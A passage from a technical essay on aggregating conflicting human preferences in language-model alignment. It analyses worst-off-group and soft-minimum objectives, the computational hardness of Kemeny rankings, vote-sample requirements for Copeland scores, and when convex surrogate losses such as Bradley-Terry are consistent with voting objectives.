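Using such a score in alignment would also require a reward model to learn $S$ from the text of the responses, and the proof applies only if the model reproduces the scores well enough to keep the Condorcet winner on top. A linear reward may not manage this, and even a flexible model could easily make errors large enough to erase a lead of 0.0004.

An and colleagues' observation is accurate about the rules in common use, but it does not hold for the Condorcet guarantee itself. The Copeland score jumps because it discards the sizes of the majorities.

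### Kinks in worst-off-group objectives

Kinks are much less of a problem than jumps or flat stretches, because the function has a useful slope on either side. Networks built from ReLU units have many kinks, and developers routinely train them by gradient descent. The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, yet An and colleagues list it as differentiable in their comparison of objectives.

A worst-off-group objective maximizes the average reward of whichever group gets the least. Suppose the three voters who rank A, B, C form one group, the two who rank B, C, A form another, and everyone gets a reward of 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their third. If a model answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the first group gets $1 + p$ on average and the second gets $2 - 2p$. The smaller of the two rises with slope 1 until $p = 1/3$ and then falls with slope −2. The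 best model is at this kink, where both groups get 4/3. It gives the Condorcet winner A a probability of only one third, and would still do so if the first group made up 99% of the voters, because the objective ignores group size. This protects small groups, but it also means the objective offers no majority guarantee.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on this objective, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each round, they find the group with the lowest average reward under the current model, then update the model to raise that group's reward. This amounts to a subgradient step. Where a single group is worst off, the subgradient is the ordinary slope. At a kink, it can be any slope between those on the two sides, so in the example it can be anything from −2 to 1.

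Subgradient steps do not settle on a kink unless they gradually shrink. With a step of 0.1 times the slope, $p$ in the example would cycle from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.2 and back to 0.3. With gradually shrinking steps, $p$ converges to 1/3. The standard convergence proof applies only to concave objectives, whose graphs never bend upwards. The minimum is concave in the model's response probabilities but not in the parameters of a neural network, so the proof does not carry over to language models.

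Developers often do not know which group a person belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each person to the one that best explains their choices, refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat. In their larger experiment, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

That experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. A single reward model fitted to equal numbers from both groups predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group outnumbered that group ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test instructions. Their own method used evenly mixed groups, so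 the fairest comparison is with a single reward model fitted to the same mix. Their method gave the worse-served group a higher win rate in all three cases, by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 percentage points. With 50 instructions, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 points, so these gains are weak evidence.

### The soft minimum

A soft minimum removes the kink altogether. For $k$ groups and a temperature $\tau$, it is

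$$G_\tau(\pi) = -\tau \log \sum_{u=1}^{k} e^{-F_u(\pi)/\tau}.$$

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the worst-off group, and at most $k$ times as large. The soft minimum is therefore at most $\tau \log k$ below the true minimum, and never above it. With four groups and a temperature of 0.1 (an inverse temperature of 10), the error is at most 0.14. A model that maximises the soft minimum also gives its worst-off group at most $\tau \log k$ less than the best achievable. In the two-group example, a temperature of 0.1 moves the best $p$ from 0.333 to 0.310, and the worst-off group gets 1.31 instead of 1.33.

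The slope of the soft minimum is a weighted average of the groups' slopes, with weights proportional to $e^{-F_u/\tau}$. The worst-off group has the largest weight, but every group contributes. This helps when the rewards are uncertain, because a small error in the estimated rewards only shifts the weights slightly. With a hard minimum, the same error can switch the whole update to the wrong group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) analyses the loss that results when training misidentifies the worst-off group.

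*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also replaces the hard choice with weights. At each step, the algorithm draws a group and one of its comparisons, multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of a constant times the loss, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence over the updates. The weighted method still optimizes the hard minimum, because the smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average. *MPO* (2025) uses this relation to connect the objective of Chakraborty and colleagues to training on a fixed weighted sum of rewards.

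At high temperatures, the soft minimum approaches the plain average minus a constant, so the temperature also sets how strongly the objective favours the worst off. *GTAlign* (2025) discusses a different family of functions for combining a user's welfare with the language model's. These functions equal the average when the parameter $\rho$ is 1 and approach the minimum as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity. *GTAlign* uses one in between, the square root of the product of the two welfare levels.

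Even with smoothing, preference comparisons alone cannot identify which group is worst off. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but can change which group counts as the worst off, so the developer has to choose a common zero and scale for the rewards. Averages can also hide bad results within a group. *APPA* (2026), for example, averages each group's scores over all test questions and reports the lowest average, so a group can do well on this measure and still get poor answers to some questions.

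Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group with its own best outcome instead of with other groups. A group's distortion is the average utility it would get from its best fixed mix of responses, divided by the average utility it gets from the trained model. Their algorithm bounds the distortion of every group at once, even when groups overlap, whereas a minimax objective controls only the largest loss. The algorithm requires each user's group memberships as input because it can give different users different mixes of responses. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the worst group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gives everyone the same mix. The proof assumes that all users' utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the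 same sharpness, so it too relies on a common scale.

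## What the jumps cost in training

Kinks barely affect training, but flat stretches and jumps cause serious problems, which differ between voting rules. The Kemeny count is hard to minimise, and the Copeland score is hard to estimate from a realistic number of votes.

### No slope to follow

The Kemeny count is flat between jumps, so it gives gradient descent no direction, and a larger reward model does not help. The slope of the loss with respect to a parameter is the slope of the loss with respect to the rewards multiplied by the slope of the rewards with respect to the parameter. The first of these two factors is zero wherever it exists, so the product is zero there too.

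In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) used the Kemeny count to rank AI agents. Its steps have no usable slope for training, so they replaced each one with a logistic curve.

Without smoothing, the developer has to search the rankings directly. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, few enough for a computer to check one by one, but twenty have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

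### Searching for the Kemeny ranking

A better search starts from the majorities. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, splits the number of disagreements into two parts:

$$\text{disagreements} = \sum_{\text{all pairs}} \text{size of the minority} \;+ \sum_{\text{overridden majorities}} \text{net votes of the majority}.$$

The first part is the same for every ranking. In the five-voter profile it is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and the order B, A, C adds 1 because it overrides the majority for A over B. If the majorities form a ranking, that ranking is optimal because it overrides none of them, and sorting finds it quickly. If they form cycles, every ranking must override some majorities, and the task is to find the ranking whose overridden majorities add the least.

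This task is NP-hard, as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved for the Kemeny rule in 1989. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of candidates, because such a method would also yield fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that four voters are enough to make the problem hard. With two voters it is easy, because any ranking must disagree with one of them on each pair they order differently, so either voter's own ranking is optimal.

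The case of three voters stayed open for 25 years. In July 2026, Peters published a hardness proof that the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had found and that he then simplified with the help of language models. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proves the same result. Both proofs use max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. In Peters's version, each point becomes six large blocks of candidates, which can be ordered in two ways with equally few disagreements, one for each side. Each link becomes two further candidates, which cause fewer disagreements if the link connects points on different sides. Anyone who could find the Kemeny ranking could therefore read the best division from it.

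Having few voters does not make the Kemeny rule easy to compute, which matters if the voters are three written principles rather than a crowd of people. Madarasi shows that the problem is hard even when every pair splits 2 to 1, but easy when every majority exceeds two thirds. It is easy in that case because the majorities cannot form a cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. Without ties, any longer cycle would imply a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about as often as they would if every pair split 84 to 16, well above two thirds, but the condition has to hold for each pair and not just on average.

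Sorting by average vote share, as the Borda rule does, never gives more than five times the minimum number of disagreements, according to *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019). A more elaborate approximation can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time, but the exponent grows roughly as $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. At an error of 10%, the exponent is about 1,000, so the method is too slow to use in practice.

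*Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) gives an exact algorithm that is fast when voters mostly agree. It starts from the Borda order, bounds how far each candidate can be from its place in an optimal ranking, and searches only within those bounds. Its running time grows exponentially with the square root of the average number of disagreements per voter.

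An approximate Kemeny ranking can lose pairwise majority consistency, the guarantee that made the rule attractive. In the five-voter profile, the Borda order violates it with 5 disagreements, only 25% above the minimum. With many candidates, a ranking within 1% of the minimum could still reverse many narrow majorities.

### One reward model for all prompts

Developers rarely need to rank twenty responses to one prompt. The contractors for InstructGPT ranked at most nine, which is few enough for an exhaustive search. Training a single reward model is harder because it has to order the responses to every prompt with the same parameters.

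A linear reward with weights $w$ ranks response $a$ above response $b$ when $w \cdot (x_a - x_b) > 0$, where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are their feature vectors. Minimising the number of disagreements is therefore a classification problem, in which each comparison is a point and each disagreement is a misclassified point. This problem is also NP-hard. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that even when some linear classifier is right on 99% of a dataset, finding one that is right on 51% is NP-hard. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any figure below 100%, and 51% by any figure above 50%. The result carries over to linear rewards because any labelled point can serve as the difference between the feature vectors of a preferred and a rejected response.

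A more flexible reward model may not avoid the difficulty. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) points out that the NP-hardness proofs cover only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. But *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that learning is also hard for algorithms that may return any classifier, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

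Known approximations are also much weaker here than for the Kemeny rule. With $n$ features, the best polynomial-time guarantee reported in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) is an error rate within a factor of about $n / \log n$ of the minimum. For 768 features, that factor is over 100, so the guarantee is useful only if the best classifier is wrong less than 1% of the time.

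All these results concern the worst case, and real preference data may be much easier to learn from. Feldman and colleagues note that linear classifiers can be learned efficiently when the wrong labels are random. Careless labelling may produce nearly random errors, but a minority with different values disagrees with the majority systematically, on particular kinds of responses.

### What single votes can estimate

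The Copeland score has a different problem. Gradient descent usually estimates the loss from a mini-batch, a small random sample of comparisons, and most preference datasets have only one vote on each pair. Suppose a loss takes the value $f_1$ when a voter prefers $a$ to $b$ and $f_0$ when the voter prefers $b$. If $w$ is the vote share of $a$, the average loss over voters is

$$w f_1 + (1 - w) f_0.$$

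This average is linear in $w$, no matter how $f_1$ and $f_0$ depend on the rewards. The Kemeny count has this form, so single votes are enough to estimate it. Ge and colleagues also study a majority-based loss, which replaces $w$ with 1 if $w > \tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. That loss is not linear in $w$, so no loss on single votes can average to it.

The limit applies to the loss, not to where its minimum lies. For an isolated pair, the fitted Bradley-Terry margin still has the sign of the majority. The difference between the losses matters when pairs share rewards, so that fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse. Training on single votes then gives a unanimous pair more influence than a narrowly decided one, whereas the majority-based loss weights them equally.

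Collecting several votes on the same pair helps only partly. With $m$ votes, any particular sequence with $k$ votes for $a$ has probability $w^k (1-w)^{m-k}$, so the expected value of anything computed from the votes is a polynomial in $w$ of degree at most $m$. *V-ECE* (2026) traces this fact to a 1946 paper by Halmos and concludes that the distance of $w$ from one half has no unbiased estimator at any sample size. The majority indicator also has no unbiased estimator, because it jumps at one half and a polynomial is continuous. If the true share $w$ is 0.6, the indicator is 1, but the expected majority verdict is 0.6 with one vote, 0.65 with three, 0.68 with five and 0.98 with 101.

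*Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) gets around the polynomial limit for some smooth functions by letting the number of votes vary. To estimate $\log(w/(1-w))$, the Bradley-Terry margin for an isolated pair, votes are collected until one differs from the first. If $k$ votes agreed before that, the estimate is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$, with its sign set by the side they favoured. This estimate is unbiased and takes an average of 3 votes for an even split and about 10 for a 90–10 split.

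The same trick cannot produce the majority indicator. A vote share just above one half and one just below it lead to almost the same sequences of votes, so any procedure that eventually stops and has bounded outputs gives almost the same average output for both.

In practice, developers accept some error. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), it is standard to merge several annotators' labels by majority vote before fitting a reward model.

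### Near ties are expensive

The number of votes needed depends on how close the pair is. Near an even split, the vote share in a sample of $n$ people has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. To tell 51% from 50% at one-sided 95% confidence, the difference of 0.01 must equal 1.645 standard errors:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}765.$$

When the true majority is 51%, a sample of about 6,800 votes has the same majority 95% of the time. But a developer who declares a majority only when the sample rules out a tie at 95% confidence would miss it about half the time. Detecting it 95% of the time under that rule takes four times as many votes.

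| True vote share | Votes for the sample majority to be right 95% of the time | Votes to rule out a tie 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 6,800 | 27,000 |
| 0.55 | 270 | 1,100 |
| 0.60 | 68 | 270 |

Each pair needs its own votes, and $m$ candidates form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so 2,000 responses form 1,999,000 pairs. If every pair split 60 to 40, collecting 68 votes on each would take about 136 million votes and still leave about 100,000 pairs with the wrong majority. These errors can create cycles that the population's real preferences do not contain. If the developer knew that the true majorities formed a ranking, an efficient sorting method would need only about 20,000 pairs, but Copeland scores in general depend on every pair.

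Near ties matter much less under the Kemeny rule than under the Copeland score. Reversing a majority of 51 to 49 adds disagreements equal to only 2% of the number of voters under Kemeny, but moves a full point from one candidate to the other under Copeland. A developer may reasonably decide not to collect thousands of votes to find out which candidate has such a narrow majority, but must then give up any guarantee that depends on the answer.

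### Where the jumps matter in the pipeline

The reinforcement learning step can use a reward that jumps. Let the model $\pi$ produce response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and receive reward $R(y)$. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters is

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) = \sum_y R(y) \nabla \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

Only the model's probabilities need to be differentiable. The reward $R(y)$ just multiplies their gradient, so it could be 1 if a panel of voters prefers $y$ to some fixed response and 0 otherwise. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of the average reward from sampled responses.

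Gradient estimates based on sampled responses can have high variance. Suppose a model with a single parameter chooses between a response that wins the vote, with probability $p$, and one that loses. The variance of the one-sample estimate is $(1-p)/p$ times the square of the true gradient. At $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is as large as the gradient. At $p = 0.01$, it is about ten times as large, and reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes about 9,900 samples. Subtracting the average reward from each reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes all the noise at $p = 0.5$, but it barely helps at $p = 0.01$, because most samples are still losing responses.

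If one randomly chosen person judges each sampled response, the average reward is a vote share, so training favours responses with high vote shares. Rewarding majority approval instead requires a panel to judge every sampled response.

Human panels cannot judge every response a model writes during training, so developers need a second model to predict the panels' verdicts. They usually fit this second model by gradient descent, which does not work on the Kemeny count because its slopes are zero. DPO would have the same problem if its loss only counted wrongly ordered pairs.

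One option is to fit a separate reward model to each person or group with a smooth loss, and have these models vote on each sampled response during reinforcement learning. The jumps then occur only in the reward. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) also end up with separate reward models, although they aim for the highest average reward across groups, not a majority guarantee. They construct a loss that trains the language model directly and reaches this goal with unlimited data, but it uses only the comparisons on which all groups agree. They prove that no such loss can use the other comparisons. Separate reward models can use them, but require considerable training and storage.

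Another option is to change the model's parameters slightly in a random direction and ask people which version they prefer. This needs no reward model, but language models have billions of parameters, and Chayti and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of parameters, even for smooth, bowl-shaped objectives.

### Voting after the model has written its responses

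Developers can also keep the vote out of training. The Habermas Machine, for example, generates several statements and holds an election among them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* describes its two rounds. In the first, a language model writes 16 statements, a second model predicts how each group member would rank them, and the system keeps the winner. It does this four times. In the second round, the group members themselves rank the four winners.

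Both rounds use the Schulze rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is a cycle, the rule compares chains of majority victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. Its result jumps, as with any rule that picks a single winner, but no step needs its gradient. The group ranks only four statements in the second round, so nobody has to compare thousands. But the group has to vote again on every new question, which would be impractical for a chatbot that answers millions of requests.

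Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze rule can let a slight majority override a minority. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, however many neutral ones there are. The developers of the Habermas Machine found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this finding is an average across experiments and does not protect the minority in any particular group.

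They propose a guarantee that gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of the voters all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a given one, that statement cannot win. In the five-voter profile, the two minority voters make up 40% of the electorate, so they can block any candidate to which they both prefer more than 60% of the candidates. They prefer B and C, two thirds of the candidates, to A, so they can block A, the Condorcet winner. All five voters prefer B to C, so together they can block C. That leaves B, which the Borda rule also picks.

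## When minimising a surrogate also achieves the voting objective

A surrogate loss is consistent for an objective if, with unlimited data, minimising the surrogate also minimises the objective. A developer with a consistent surrogate can run gradient descent on it and ignore the jumps in the voting objective. For a single pair of responses, many losses are consistent, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Consistent surrogates are much harder to find for three or more responses, because each response has only one reward but appears in several comparisons.

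### A single pair

Suppose a fraction $w$ of voters prefers $a$ to $b$, and the reward model gives $a$ a margin of $m$. The average loss is

$$w\,\ell(m) + (1-w)\,\ell(-m).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the votes, is smallest at $m = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$, the log-odds of the vote share $w$. The log-odds are positive when $w$ is above one half and negative when below, so the sign of the fitted margin gives the majority direction. An and colleagues include a temperature $\tau$, which multiplies the best margin by $\tau$ without changing its sign.

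Other losses work for the same reason. The slope of the average loss at $m = 0$ is $(2w-1)\,\ell'(0)$, so if $\ell'(0)$ is negative and a majority prefers $a$, the average loss falls as $m$ rises above zero. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) cites a theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe that a convex loss is consistent for one pair if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. The hinge loss meets this condition because its kink is at 1. The loss $\max(0,-m)$ does not, because its kink is at 0. With a 60–40 split, its average is smallest at $m = 0$, which leaves the pair unordered.

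### One reward for several comparisons

With three responses, reward differences can match the log-odds of every pair only if the log-odds of A over C equal the sum of those for A over B and B over C. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, then about 69% must prefer A to C. With any other share, the Bradley-Terry loss cannot reach its minimum on all three pairs at once.

In the five-voter profile, where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for A over C and infinite for B over C. Adding the margins for A over B and B over C gives an infinite margin for A over C, but the direct comparison gives 0.41. The fitted scores are a compromise that ranks B above A, as Borda does, although fitting each pair separately would have ordered all three pairs correctly.

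Log-odds generally don't add up across a population whose members differ, even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of such people need not follow any single Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the population has a margin of 2 for A over B and another 2 for B over C, and the other half is indifferent. The population's log-odds are 0.80 for each of these pairs but only 1.05 for A over C, rather than the 1.60 a Bradley-Terry model would require. A fitted Bradley-Terry model still ranks them A, B, C. The misfit changes the order only when it outweighs a majority, so narrow majorities are the most likely to be reversed.

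### Why convex losses miss the Kemeny ranking

Duchi and colleagues study the ranking of search results. The standard objective there is pairwise disagreement, which is the Kemeny count with a weight on each comparison. They assume unlimited data and allow each item any score, so their negative results are not due to limited data or a weak model.

One of these results follows from the NP-hardness of finding a Kemeny ranking. Standard algorithms minimise most convex functions quickly, to any fixed accuracy. The Kemeny count takes only finitely many values, so if a convex loss on the rewards were consistent, we could find a Kemeny ranking quickly by minimising the loss accurately enough and sorting the rewards. Duchi and colleagues therefore conclude that no such loss exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast solution.

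Computing time cannot fully explain why convex losses fail, because they already fail with three candidates, where all six rankings can be checked by hand. Suppose 41 voters rank A, B, C, 39 rank B, C, A and 20 rank C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle, and the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which overrides only the weakest majority. If two of the 41 voters switch to B, C, A, the Kemeny ranking becomes B, C, A, which moves A from first to last.

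The rewards that minimise a convex loss normally change gradually with the votes. For A to fall from first to last, its reward must drop below B's and then below C's, so the order passes through B, A, C. The Bradley-Terry fit returns that order both before and after the two voters switch. It is a poor compromise by Kemeny's standard because it overrides majorities totalling 40 net votes, when another order would override only 18.

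Convex losses can fail even when the votes conflict less severely. Duchi and colleagues define a low-noise condition, which requires that whenever majorities prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, the net votes for $a$ over $c$ are at least the sum of the net votes for $a$ over $b$ and for $b$ over $c$. The majorities then form a ranking, which is easy to find. Duchi and colleagues prove that even under this condition, no convex loss on margins is consistent, whether or not it weights some comparisons more than others. Requiring larger margins for stronger preferences does not help either.

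A small example shows how the Bradley-Terry loss fails under this condition. It uses 30 single comparisons, unevenly spread over three pairs.

| Pair | Votes | Net votes | Log-odds | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 to 0 | 2 | infinite | 0.57 |
| B over C | 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| A over C | 13 to 10 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The net votes satisfy the condition, since 3 = 2 + 1, and the majority ranking is A, B, C. But the fit returns A, C, B, because the 23 votes on A against C keep C's score close to A's, while the two unanimous votes push B's score further down.

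This failure happens only when some pairs receive more votes than others. If every pair receives the same number of votes and the condition holds, a candidate that beats another also does at least as well against every third candidate. It therefore has the higher Borda average, and the fit with free rewards gives the majority order. So the developer can avoid this problem by collecting comparisons evenly. But the condition is hard to satisfy. With 100 votes on each pair, no candidate can lead another by more than 100 votes, so in a majority ranking of eleven candidates the average lead between neighbours is at most 10 votes, a split of 55 to 45. The five-voter profile violates the condition because its voters are unanimous about B and C.

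Survey data suggest that the mix of comparisons matters in practice. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated what standard preference training would learn from different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These results come from a fitted model of the respondents, who did not compare the answers in pairs.

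### One number for every pair

Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, asked how many numbers a model must output before a convex surrogate can be consistent. For pairwise disagreement over $r$ items, they prove that the minimum lies between

$$\frac{r(r-1)}{2} - 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r(r-1)}{2}.$$

The upper figure is the number of pairs. InstructGPT labellers ranked at most nine responses at once. For nine responses, a reward model outputs 9 numbers, but a convex consistent surrogate needs at least 34. For twenty responses, the surrogate needs at least 188.

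Duchi and colleagues conjectured in 2010 that no convex loss with one score per item could be consistent for this objective. Calauzènes and colleagues proved in 2012 that none exists if the final ranking comes from sorting the scores. Ramaswamy and Agarwal extend this result to any way of getting the ranking from the scores, once there are enough items. Unlike the argument from NP-hardness, their proof does not depend on whether P = NP.

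The theorem requires the surrogate to work for every distribution of judgements, where a judgement can be any set of comparisons without a cycle. If a developer knew that the votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, one reward per response would be enough. Restricting voters to complete rankings would not help much, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the order of only that pair. The pairs therefore remain independent, and the same method of proof gives almost the same bound.

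A surrogate that uses one number per pair is easy to construct. We can fit each pair separately with the Bradley-Terry loss, convert the fitted log-odds back into vote shares, and search for the ranking with the fewest disagreements. In the five-voter profile, the fitted log-odds of 0.41, 0.41 and infinity have the right signs, and the search returns A, B, C. This does not contradict the hardness result, because although the fitting is easy, the search is still the original NP-hard problem.

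This difficulty does not arise for some ranking objectives. Search engines often use measures that give each item a relevance score and penalise mistakes near the top most heavily. Duchi and colleagues show that for a common family of these measures, the best ranking sorts the items by their average scores, after a suitable rescaling. Sorting is easy, and convex consistent surrogates exist with one output per item. The Borda rule also sorts candidates by an average, so the Bradley-Terry loss is a consistent surrogate for it when each candidate's reward can vary freely and comparisons are spread evenly. The loss is inconsistent only for objectives that depend on majorities or disagreements in ways that averages do not capture.

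### Models that cannot separate every pair

The ranking results above assume that the model can give each response any reward. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study consistency within a restricted class of models, such as neural networks of a given design. Their target is the share of comparisons that a model orders differently from the label. They treat the label as evidence of a correct order and do not analyse a voting rule. But if the labels are votes from people who disagree, this share is the Kemeny count divided by the number of comparisons.

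Their negative theorem concerns pairs of near-synonymous responses. If no model in the class can separate the two responses by a margin above 0.01, the best model achieves a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.688, while a model that gives both the same reward has a loss of 0.693. A model can thus come within 0.005 of the minimum without learning the preference. Since the margin limit can be arbitrarily small, no general bound can guarantee that a small excess loss implies a small ranking error.

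The abstract makes the stronger claim that driving the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this is true only of the excess loss above the minimum. Every wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the average loss approached zero, the ranking error would too. But when people disagree, the average loss cannot get near zero. If people split 84 to 16 on every pair, the lowest possible average loss is 0.44, which by this reasoning guarantees only that the ranking error is below 64%.

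The theorem also assumes that there is a pair that every model in the class scores almost equally. A network whose outputs can grow without limit does not meet this condition, because scaling up its rewards widens every margin. Mohri and Zhong use this scaling to show that, on a finite dataset with no conflicting labels, a model that can order all the pairs correctly can drive both the loss and the ranking error to zero. This positive result excludes disagreement by assumption. Which of the two theorems describes a real language model depends on how tightly its training limits the margins.

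As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a minimum margin $\gamma$. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least $\gamma$, the excess ranking error would be at most the excess loss divided by $\beta\gamma$, where $\beta$ is the scale in the DPO loss. They measure both excesses against the best the class can do on each pair separately, so the excesses include any error or loss caused by conflicts between pairs. In the five-voter profile, even the best-fitting rewards have an excess loss of about 0.11 per pair.

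Continuous models cannot keep such a margin everywhere. If a model prefers response A for one prompt and response B for another, its margin must pass through zero as the first prompt changes gradually into the second. Mohri and Zhong therefore replace the strict requirement with a shifted loss, $\ell(m-\gamma)$, which penalises margins below $\gamma$. This adds a term to their bound, the approximation gap, to account for margins that fall short of $\gamma$.

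This gap makes the bound uninformative for closely divided votes. Let $q$ be the share of the minority on a pair. For any convex loss that is never negative,

$$(1-q)\,\ell(m-\gamma) + q\,\ell(-m-\gamma) \;\ge\; q\big[\ell(m-\gamma) + \ell(-m-\gamma)\big] \;\ge\; 2q\,\ell(-\gamma).$$

Mohri and Zhong define the gap as the smallest value of the left side, divided by $\ell(-\gamma)$, minus $q$. The gap is therefore at least $q$. But choosing the wrong order adds only $1-2q$ to the ranking error, which is no more than $q$ when the minority share $q$ is a third or more. In that case, the bound allows the wrong order whatever the value of $\gamma$.

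Mohri and Zhong also adapt the margin to how much two responses differ in meaning. In their tests, language models trained with this version of DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of response quality. This is evidence that the method improves responses on average, but it does not test whether the method follows majorities.

### Average reward with a vote from every group

Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, give each type its own reward function, and look for the language model that maximises the average reward across types, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. This objective takes account of how strongly each type feels, so it is not a voting rule. They prefer the average to a worst-off-group objective partly because adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change how the average ranks responses.

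Anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average, as Shirali and colleagues prove, so they consider much richer data in which one person of each type judges every pair. They assume that the types are equally common and that each follows the Bradley-Terry model. Let $m_u$ be type $u$'s margin for $a$ over $b$. Because $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$,

$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose } a)}{P(\text{all types choose } b)} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(m_u)}{\sigma(-m_u)} = e^{\sum_u m_u}.$$

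Among the unanimous records, the log-odds equal the number of types times the average margin. So a Bradley-Terry loss that uses only these records and multiplies its margin by the number of types is consistent for the average reward.

Suppose three types prefer $a$ by 1 point and two prefer $b$ by 2 points, so the average favours $b$ by 0.2 points. Unanimous choices of $b$ are $e$ times as common as unanimous choices of $a$, as the formula predicts, but only about 2% of the records are unanimous, and the loss discards the rest.

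Their theorem that no consistent loss can use the disputed records applies when there are more than three types. It covers losses that train the language model directly and depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities of the trained and reference models. Intuitively, the frequency of a split vote depends on the average preference and also on how preferences are distributed among the types, which cannot be recovered from those probabilities.

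An experiment with Llama-3-8B simulated three voter types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. The three votes on each pair were redrawn until all agreed, and the agreed label was used for training. The resulting DPO model matched the order given by the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO trained on one random type's vote per pair. For separate reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. The consensus labels required more votes per pair, so the experiment does not show which method makes better use of a fixed number of votes.

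The theorem leaves open whether direct training could learn to follow majorities efficiently. With an odd number of types, every record in such a dataset has a majority, so a loss aimed at majorities could use the disputed records as well as the unanimous ones.

### What can give way

A developer who wants the Kemeny ranking or the majority order has to give up convexity, change the data, or change what the model outputs.

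A non-convex loss can approximate the Kemeny count as closely as the developer likes, for example by replacing each step with a sigmoid curve. The problem remains NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to find the minimum in every case. Training a neural network is already a non-convex problem because of how the rewards depend on its parameters, but a non-convex loss can make training harder still. The Bradley-Terry loss has a steep slope on badly misordered pairs, whereas a close approximation of a step is almost flat there, so gradient descent does little to correct them.

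Changing the data means combining several people's judgements before fitting the model, which requires several votes on each pair. Duchi and colleagues average the loss over all groups of $k$ judgements on the same query, and let $k$ grow with the dataset. They prove that this converges to the best ranking for objectives that have a consistent surrogate once the judgements are combined. Combining votes does not make the Kemeny ranking easier to find, but it can help with majority consistency, which applies only when the majorities already form a ranking.

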